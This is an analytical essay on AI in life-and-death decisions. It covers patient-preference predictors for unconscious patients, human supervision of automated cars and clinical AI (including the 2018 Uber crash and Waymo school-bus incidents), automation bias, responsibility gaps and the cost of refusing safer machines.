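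Language models have reached similar accuracy. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment. In another, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, but more questions didn't help. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* ran a similar test on 50 synthetic patients based on real choices about cancer care, where random guesses would be right half the time.

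A model can do fairly well on such tests by learning what most patients want. According to Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, it remains unclear whether language models can predict how one patient's choices differ from another's.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found little sign that language models can predict a person's decisions from only a few examples. Giving the models 20 of a person's earlier decisions about who should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. P4 might do better because it would use fine-tuning, but nobody has shown this for decisions about life-sustaining treatment.

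A test in Singapore had a more encouraging headline result. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 people each trained a GPT-4o agent to represent them by describing their values and correcting its answers. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (87%).

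But the agent's recommendation matched people's original choice in only 56 cases (75%). In nine more, they accepted the opposite answer after reading the agent's reasons. They may have thought more carefully, or the agent may have persuaded them. An unconscious patient can't reconsider or be persuaded, so 75% is the better measure of how well the agent could predict her choice. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports only the 87% figure.

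Language models can influence patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which a model's advice influenced the resuscitation preferences of patients with advanced cancer at least roughly as much as clinicians' advice did. The trial doesn't show that either group made choices that fitted their values better.

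Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because of a study in which researchers built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than that of most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the simulations would be right about 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review. The comparison is rough, because survey questions about attitudes differ from decisions about treatment.

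Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a University of Washington project that aims to predict patients' preferences correctly about two thirds of the time. Testing this on real patients will be hard because the researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to answer, so his results won't cover patients who die.

### Objections to predicting a patient's wishes

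Some critics argue that a correct guess isn't consent. If the woman never considered ventilation, using a computer to predict her answer doesn't give her a choice. Supporters reply that her daughter would also be guessing, so rejecting predictions for this reason would rule out many of the decisions families already make.

That reply justifies using a prediction as evidence, but it doesn't make the prediction the woman's own decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions to help judge a patient's best interests, which doesn't require treating the predictions as the patient's decision. Earp and colleagues discuss having a predictor draft an advance directive while the woman is well. She could then correct and approve it, which would make the decision hers.

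Predictions based on groups can also misrepresent individuals. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical program called CareDecider advising on a woman in a coma after a car crash. Its data show that she is strongly religious and that 97% of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. Using this and other factors, it predicts with 94% confidence that she wants treatment. If she is one of the few strongly religious users who don't, her doctors may never find out.

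The records may reflect unequal treatment. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this to cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such orders couldn't easily distinguish patients who wanted resuscitation from those who didn't trust their doctors enough to discuss it.

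P4 should reduce the problem by using personal data, but Marchegiani doubts this in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026). If the woman wrote about ventilation, her doctors can read it themselves. Otherwise, the model will rely on what other people want and make its answer sound personal.

The argument is convincing for patients who left either a clear statement or nothing relevant. It is weaker for someone who left many indirect clues, such as years of emails about how much she valued her independence. A model might combine these better than a busy relative. But it would have to show the original messages, because otherwise nobody could tell whether its answer came from them or from other people's preferences.

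People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. If 30 of 100 patients had changed their minds about ventilation since recording their wishes, a model that predicted those recorded wishes perfectly would still be wrong about what those 30 now want. Supporters point out that relatives and written directives have the same problem, and that P4 could use data from the patient's last few weeks. Recent data would help only if the patient had expressed the new view in some form.

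Finally, supporters and critics disagree about how a prediction would affect the family. A daughter who isn't sure what her mother wanted might feel less alone with the decision. But if she disagreed with the prediction, she might feel she had to prove it wrong. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor could even give surrogates and doctors a moral or legal duty to follow it.

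Earp and colleagues reply that using P4 should be optional. Families could decline to see the prediction, unless the patient was known to want it, and people would remain responsible for the decision. They add that a prediction that contradicts a relative's choice might help her notice that she is following her own wishes instead of the patient's. It could also make her feel guilty for years about a choice that was right, so researchers should measure families' distress as well as accuracy.

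### Partial and full replacement

In partial replacement, doctors would consider a model's survival estimate alongside their own examination, and the daughter would hear a prediction of her mother's wishes but could reject it. In full replacement, software would stop the ventilator, or order staff to stop it, without anyone reviewing the case. None of the researchers discussed here proposes full replacement. Earp and colleagues want P4 to support human decisions, and Batôt and Belli argue that AI can't be a morally responsible agent.

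CareDecider, an imaginary system that McElfresh and colleagues invented to start a discussion, comes closest to fully replacing the surrogate. Patients would sign a legal document naming the software as their healthcare proxy, and a doctor would enter the prognosis and receive an estimate of what the patient wanted. If the doctor had to follow that estimate, the software would replace the surrogate entirely, though a doctor would still make the prognosis and carry out the decision. McElfresh and colleagues contrast CareDecider with PrefList, another imaginary system, which uses the same kind of model only to choose which questions to ask a patient in advance. Doctors would then see the patient's own answers instead of a prediction, although a biased model might still choose the wrong questions.

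Some participants in Singapore also imagined their agent as a legal proxy that could defend their wishes if their family disagreed. Others wanted a person to approve its decisions.

Removing the person who reviews a decision to stop ventilation would save very little time. The review might take an hour, and doctors following guidelines already have to wait for days, whereas a defibrillator must act within seconds.

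The pressure to rely on a predictor will probably be strongest for patients who have no one to speak for them. NUS Medicine is developing P4 partly for people who are growing old alone. With no relative to question the prediction, a doctor who simply accepted it would in practice be letting the software decide. These patients therefore have the most to gain from testing a predictor while they are well and writing down what it gets wrong about their wishes.

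## Does a human supervisor make an automated decision safer?

A doctor who checks a prediction before stopping a ventilator may catch a fatal mistake, and so may a backup driver who watches a self-driving car. But either can miss the mistake or overrule a machine that was right. Supervision helps only if the person can notice a problem, understand it and act in time, and is right more often than the machine when overruling it.

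### When a supervisor helps

A car at 110 km/h travels about 92 metres in three seconds. A driver who needs three seconds to take over can't respond in time to an obstacle that is closer than that when the car alerts her.

Even with enough time, a supervisor can do harm. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and its supervisor catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions.

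| Machine's error rate | Errors without her | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

If a supervisor catches a share c of the machine's errors and turns a share w of its correct decisions into errors, she reduces total errors only when the machine's error rate is above w/(c + w). In this example, c is 0.5 and w is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%. She cuts a poor machine's error rate by a third, but makes a good machine's error rate two and a half times as high.

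This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they often aren't. If a missed error did 20 times as much harm as a wrong overruling, the supervisor would help whenever the machine's error rate was above about 0.2%. In emergency braking, a missed error often does far more harm than a wrong overruling. The calculation also assumes that she catches half of the errors however rare they are, which is optimistic for someone who sees one a month.

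### Taking back the wheel

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about takeovers, in which a person resumes control from a machine. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In a meta-analysis it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so a system designed for the average driver would give them too little time.

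Takeovers in real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers. The average may be this short because many of those drivers had the job of watching the road.

Heavy traffic can delay a driver's takeover from an automated car more than a phone call does. In one experiment, young drivers needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, and talking on the phone added less than 0.2 seconds in either. Tasks that occupy the eyes do slow takeovers, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021).

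A driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand what is happening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that takeover time alone isn't enough to judge whether a takeover is safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. Researchers therefore recommend giving drivers far more time than they need to react. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to make their first input, and the budgets left them six more seconds after that. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 264 metres in those 8.65 seconds.

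Each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the time drivers take to resume control, which still leaves them most of that second to look around and manoeuvre. But very early warnings bring little further benefit and can do harm, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may think the request to take over is a false alarm.

Mercedes's Drive Pilot system gave drivers ten seconds to take back control. It let them look at their phones while it drove on motorways at up to 95 km/h, in good weather and behind another vehicle, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). Mercedes paused the system in January 2026, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop its own in April. The systems were expensive and worked in few situations, so we can infer little from their withdrawal about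 whether the handovers were safe.

Under UN Regulation 157 (copy published by MarkLines), an automated lane-keeping system must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. It must also switch off any film or game on the car's own screens as soon as it makes the request. The ability to stop is the more important safeguard, because a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond, however long the warning lasts.

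Below Level 3, a driver may get no request to take over and has to notice the car's mistakes herself. The backup driver in Uber's test car had the same task.

### The Uber crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

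| Seconds before impact | Software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
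| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around; began a one-second wait before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept failing to detect that she was walking into the car's path.

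Uber added the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car didn't alert her when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s². It wouldn't brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

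The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began. By the stopping formula, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

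Vasquez looked down six seconds before the collision and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only after the impact. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the software first detected her, and a driver who took one second to react could have stopped in about 46 metres. Vasquez could therefore have waited three seconds to see whether the car would brake by itself and still have stopped in time.

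Staying attentive was the difficult part of Vasquez's job. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to guard against complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

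Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 but did not charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the authorities said she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone, and that Uber should have put a second employee in the car.

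*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. An attentive operator would have had several seconds to respond, so a more useful question is whether Uber could expect one person to stay attentive through hours of uneventful driving. Uber could have relied less on its operator by fixing the software, as it later did. It told investigators that the revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

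### The Austin school bus

Vasquez had too little time to react once she looked up. Lack of time does not excuse the remote worker in the Austin school-bus case of 12 January 2026, because the car had already stopped.

An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, but three cars drove past it. The Waymo then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan. The worker gave the wrong answer and the Waymo drove past the bus too, but nobody was hurt.

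Waymo's software had made its own mistakes around school buses. Officials in Texas counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. On 12 January, however, the car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was. The NTSB hasn't determined why the worker gave the wrong answer.

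Waymo could let remote workers make its cars more cautious around school buses but not less. A car would then pass a bus only if both its software and the worker judged that the signals were off. If the software missed active signals 5% of the time and the worker missed them 2% of the time, both would miss them only 0.1% of the time, provided their errors were independent. However, glare in the same camera image could mislead them both. Cars would also wait longer behind buses whose signals were off, but a delay of a few minutes is much less serious than a death.

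According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo passed another stopped bus on 25 March. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote workers.

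### Automation bias in medicine

The remote worker gave a machine wrong information, but doctors more often get a wrong answer from one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead a doctor to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from about 80% to 20%.

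*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably meaning ten times the odds, which would raise 50% accuracy to 91%). Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. According to the paper, people also defer more when an answer is harder to check, and explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

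*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

Experiments like these often include many wrong answers, so they show how people respond to errors but not how often errors cause harm in a clinic. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help from those of specialists who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. But the similarity also gives no sign that the chatbot improved their decisions. Some people rely too little on a machine, as may have happened in Copenhagen, where alerts barely changed how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised.

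### Do people and AI do better together?

A hospital choosing between a doctor, an AI and a doctor with an AI needs to compare all three. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

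| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

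Two tasks from the same study illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 answers, they changed four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so for every 100 answers, they changed 17 more from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

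The experiments behind these averages differed widely, and many of the participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. But a trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, had a similar result. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest benefit for decisions about patient care, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Both trials used written material, which favours a language model.

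People may supervise AI better if they learn whether decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants got this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These findings are tentative because the reanalysis compares different studies.

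People often get little feedback on life-and-death decisions. A backup driver who brakes for a pedestrian never learns whether the car would have braked too, although researchers can simulate the event without the driver's intervention. When a patient's ventilator has been stopped, nobody can simulate what would have happened if it had been left on.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Relying on a machine may also make people worse at the task they are meant to check. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, finding adenomas in more patients lowers the risk of bowel cancer and death.

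Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

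The study, published in 2025, wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the detection rate may already have been falling. The effect remained after adjusting for several such differences, but three months on either side is too short to show whether it lasts. The review found no other study that measured loss of skill directly.

If the effect is real, it weakens the case for human backup, because patients would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable and doctors might catch fewer of its errors when it was in use. In the first example in this section, a supervisor who caught 30% of the machine's errors instead of 50% would help only if the machine's error rate was above 6.3%, up from 3.8%. Hospitals could check for the effect by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking how much they find.

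### Does more time make supervision better?

A few more seconds can help drivers supervise an automated car. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had seven or eight seconds to take over generally did so more safely than those who had four or five. But the car in those experiments had reached a situation it couldn't handle, so the driver was more capable than the car and mainly needed time to act.

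Extra time helps much less when the person performs worse than the machine or can't check its answer. The physicians in the language-model trial spent about nine minutes on each case, but using a model that outscored them barely improved their results. The remote worker in Austin could have taken more time by keeping the car waiting. A law requiring human oversight can guarantee that a supervisor has the time and authority to object, but not that they can tell when an objection is justified.

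Time improves supervision when the supervisor uses it to gather information that the model didn't use. The doctors treating the woman on the ventilator can repeat the scan after the sedatives have worn off, and they can ask her daughter what her mother meant when she talked about living with a disability. If they spend that time rereading the model's estimate, they will probably just become more confident in it. They could reduce that risk by writing down their own prognosis before they see the model's.

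The hospital could also apply the rule suggested for school buses and withdraw treatment for a poor prognosis only if the doctors and the model had reached that prognosis independently. This would protect patients from a mistaken poor prognosis by either one alone, but would also prolong some treatment that patients wouldn't have wanted.

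## Should a person decide even where a machine does better?

Keeping a person in charge is harder to justify when the machine has the better record and a human supervisor spoils more decisions than she corrects. Suppose a driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose also that hospital software judges unconscious patients' chances better than their doctors do and predicts their wishes better than their families do. Waymo's record makes the first assumption plausible. Nobody has come close to establishing the second, but some philosophers think a person should decide even if it is true.

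### Can a machine judge ends?

In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expect AI to become a powerful tool for choosing means, such as the treatment most likely to cure a disease. They think it has little to offer on ends, meaning what the treatment is for. Their examples include whether to seek a longer life at the risk of losing one's dignity, and whether to turn off a father's ventilator.

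One argument for having a person decide is that stopping a ventilator requires a judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. On this view, people should take moral advice seriously only from someone who can accept responsibility for it, such as a friend who would have to live with having given it. A machine has no life in which to accept that responsibility, so its view on the ventilator should carry no weight.

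Sparrow and Hatherley also predicted that machines wouldn't be able to reason about such questions for the foreseeable future, but that prediction is out of date. In Singapore, some people accepted the opposite of their first answer when language models generated reasons for or against resuscitation. The main argument still holds, though, because a machine can produce a fluent argument without being committed to any of it.

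Supporters of the software can reply that a preference predictor estimates what the woman on the ventilator would choose, given her own values. That is a factual question, so the software doesn't need to give moral advice.

This reply assumes that there is a fact to predict. Kozlovski draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to doubt that there always is one (*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, 2023). Suppose the woman could weigh three more weeks of ventilation, with a 10% chance of waking severely disabled, against stopping now. She might find neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, raising the chance to 11% would make continuing better. But she might still find neither better, which would mean they weren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par".

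Kozlovski argues that a choice like this has no right answer for data to reveal. The person has to commit herself to one option, and in doing so she partly decides who she is. If she hands the choice to an algorithm, she gives up that chance to define herself.

The argument is persuasive for a conscious patient but weaker for the woman on the ventilator, who can't commit herself to anything. If her earlier life doesn't settle what she would choose, her daughter can't discover the answer either. The daughter can make a commitment on her mother's behalf, but then her mother is no longer writing her own story. The best argument for letting the daughter decide is that she loved her mother and will live with the result, which is close to what Sparrow and Hatherley mean by standing behind a judgement.

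This argument doesn't count against a car that brakes for a child. Everyone agrees that the child should be protected, and a human driver with one second to react wouldn't have reflected on it. Kozlovski cites driving as a high-stakes task that people already delegate, so he doesn't think high stakes alone rule delegation out. The argument applies to the people who decide how a car should divide risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver, because they have months to choose and can publicly take responsibility for their choice.

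### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

If a doctor stops the ventilator too early, the family knows whom to question. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that when a learning machine makes the decision, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it.
2. A learning machine changes with experience, so its makers and operators can't, even in principle, predict what it will do.
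3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, which can't feel guilt or suffer punishment.
4. So a machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow added the third step in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Matthias's definition, in which the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". *Responsibility Gaps* defines the gap more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear.

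Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face the responsibility gap. He didn't conclude that people should keep making the decisions. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think nobody can close this gap and "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope.

Sparrow and Hatherley take the deflationist side on medicine, although Sparrow had helped to make the responsibility gap famous. They reject the first step in the argument for it. A doctor who prescribes a cancer drug can't predict whether it will work for a particular patient, but others can still judge whether she was right to prescribe it. They can likewise judge whether a hospital had good enough evidence to rely on its software. The designer is responsible for how the software performs, the hospital and the doctor for using it, and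 the doctor for acting on its output. If all of them took reasonable care and the patient still dies, the death is a misfortune, like one caused by an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

This works well as long as a doctor acts on the output. In full replacement no doctor does, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever bought the software and whoever approved it. A regulator would have to name those people beforehand, because otherwise each could point to the others. (Who has to pay compensation is a separate, legal question.)

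Blame is only part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. For example, a company can compensate a victim's family generously and still be unable to explain what its software did.

Keeping a person in charge may not close any of these gaps. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. A passenger told to supervise a car's last-second braking would be even worse off, because she couldn't prevent the crash even if she was watching.

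The responsibility gap is a poor reason to bring back the driver in the case of the braking car. People often excuse a driver who had no time to think, so nobody may be to blame for a human driver's crash either. In a hospital, a doctor is already responsible for the patient and has time to think about her decisions, so the hospital would create the gap by taking those decisions away from her. But even if the gap is real, giving families someone to blame seems a poor reason to let more patients die.

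### Are people owed reasons and a hearing?

Susienka goes further than the other critics and thinks it can be wrong to leave a decision to AI even when the AI reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Her argument is about people such as doctors and judges, who have special duties to those they decide about.

1. A doctor owes her patient recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a person.
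2. In a life-changing decision, this means that someone must grasp what it means for this patient's life and take it on as her own.
3. Software can't do that, and neither can a doctor who merely reports its output.
4. So the patient is wronged even if the decision is correct.

Sparrow and Hatherley make a related point about explanations. They cite the philosopher Alex John London, who notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. If only the outcome matters, a reliable machine that nobody understands is no worse than aspirin. But patients also want to make their own choices, and people treated differently from others are owed reasons they could recognise as relevant. The daughter can't tell from a bare survival estimate what assumptions about a worthwhile life went into a recommendation to stop treatment.

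Susienka also says that a patient deserves a judgement about her own case instead of a report on people who resemble her, since probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This claim about probability is too strong. Doctors rely on probabilities when they read a brain scan, and if these had no bearing on the woman on the ventilator, they would have no prognosis to give her daughter.

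A compromise in which the software decides and a doctor kindly explains the decision would not give the daughter a hearing, because nothing she said could change the result. The doctor needs the power to overrule the software, and will sometimes use it wrongly. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a supervisor raised a good machine's errors from 10 to 25. So a right to a human decision can lead to more deaths, unless the hearing brings out enough facts that the software lacked, such as what the woman said last month about living with a disability.

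Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that a person from a group the courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She wants the public to debate which decisions should carry a right to a human decision.

She also sets driving apart, because drivers often can't retake control in time and have no special relationship with the people they meet. Her argument thus has little force against automated braking. A child in the road can't make her case to a human driver either, and a driver who brakes by reflex has no reasons to give her. After a crash, the family may learn more if the car was automated. Investigators reconstructed what Uber's software did in fractions of a second, which no driver could have recalled. The record showed the causes of the crash, but people at the company had to supply the reasons, such as why Uber had added a one-second wait before braking.

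People can be heard much earlier, when a company sets its policy. When the school district in Austin asked Waymo to stop driving while buses picked up children, Waymo had plenty of time to listen and to give reasons for refusing.

### One error, repeated everywhere

If one doctor misreads a scan, a colleague at the next hospital may read it correctly, but hospitals that all use the same software may all make the same mistake. Sparrow and Hatherley estimate that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while a faulty AI could affect hundreds of thousands.

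They expect hospitals to end up in this position because each has a duty to use the best system available, so all of them will tend to buy the same one. Its developer then gets the most data and can improve it further, which drives out competitors. Doctors who trust the system and are out of practice are also less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals each make 100 prognoses a year. If doctors get 2% wrong, they make about 2,000 errors a year, and the total barely changes because the errors are spread across many doctors. If all the hospitals shared software with a 1% error rate, it would make about 1,000 errors a year. But if a bad update raised that rate to 30% for a year, the software would make 30,000.

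If that happened once a century, the software would still average about 1,290 errors a year, fewer than the doctors make. It would lose its advantage only if such years occurred more than once every 29 years. Fast detection would help a great deal, since correcting the fault after a month would limit that year's total to about 3,400.

Human errors are also less varied than the argument assumes, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. For decades, for example, they set implantable defibrillators to treat too soon.

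Unlike the other arguments, this one doesn't weaken when time is short. A braking fault across a whole fleet is just as dangerous whether or not a human driver would have had time to think. But crashes are noticed quickly, and a company can test new software in a few cars first. In healthcare, a fault could go unnoticed for years, because a wrong prediction of death can be self-fulfilling.

Repeated error is therefore a strong reason to keep independent judgement in decisions to end treatment. Either a doctor or a second system could provide that judgement. Sparrow and Hatherley note that running two systems is expensive, largely because each has to fit into the hospital's records and routines, and the money could have gone to patients. A doctor who examines the patient anyway can give a second opinion more cheaply.

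### What does refusing the machine cost?

Keeping people in charge of a life-and-death task that machines do better means accepting extra deaths. If human drivers kill r people per mile, machines would reduce that rate by a fraction s, and machines could drive M miles each year, then each year of keeping human drivers on those miles results in r × M × s extra deaths.

The table uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumes that machines could replace human drivers for 100 billion miles a year, roughly 3% of American driving. With people driving, about 1,090 people would die over that distance.

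| Reduction in deaths with machines | Lives lost per year of refusal | Lives lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 218 | 1,090 |
| 50% | 545 | 2,725 |
| 80% | 872 | 4,360 |

Refusing to let a safer machine decide seems less harmful than it is, because we can calculate how many people would die as a result but not who they would be. A cyclist killed by a driverless car has a name and a family who can appear on the news, whereas people who are alive because a car braked sooner will never know it.

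The calculation depends on the machine being safer. Suppose it might cause 20% fewer deaths or 10% more. Over 100 billion miles a year, it would prevent 218 deaths or add 109, so introducing it would save lives on average if the chance that it is safer is above one in three. On these figures, waiting for near-certainty would be a mistake. But a regulator can start with a small fleet and expand it as the evidence improves.

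Sparrow and Hatherley conclude from similar considerations that doctors will be obliged to defer to a machine whenever it brings about better outcomes for patients than people doing the same task. This is consistent with their doubts about ends if the duty covers only tasks whose purpose is already settled, such as braking for a child or estimating whether a patient will wake. It would not cover deciding whether her chance of waking is worth pursuing.

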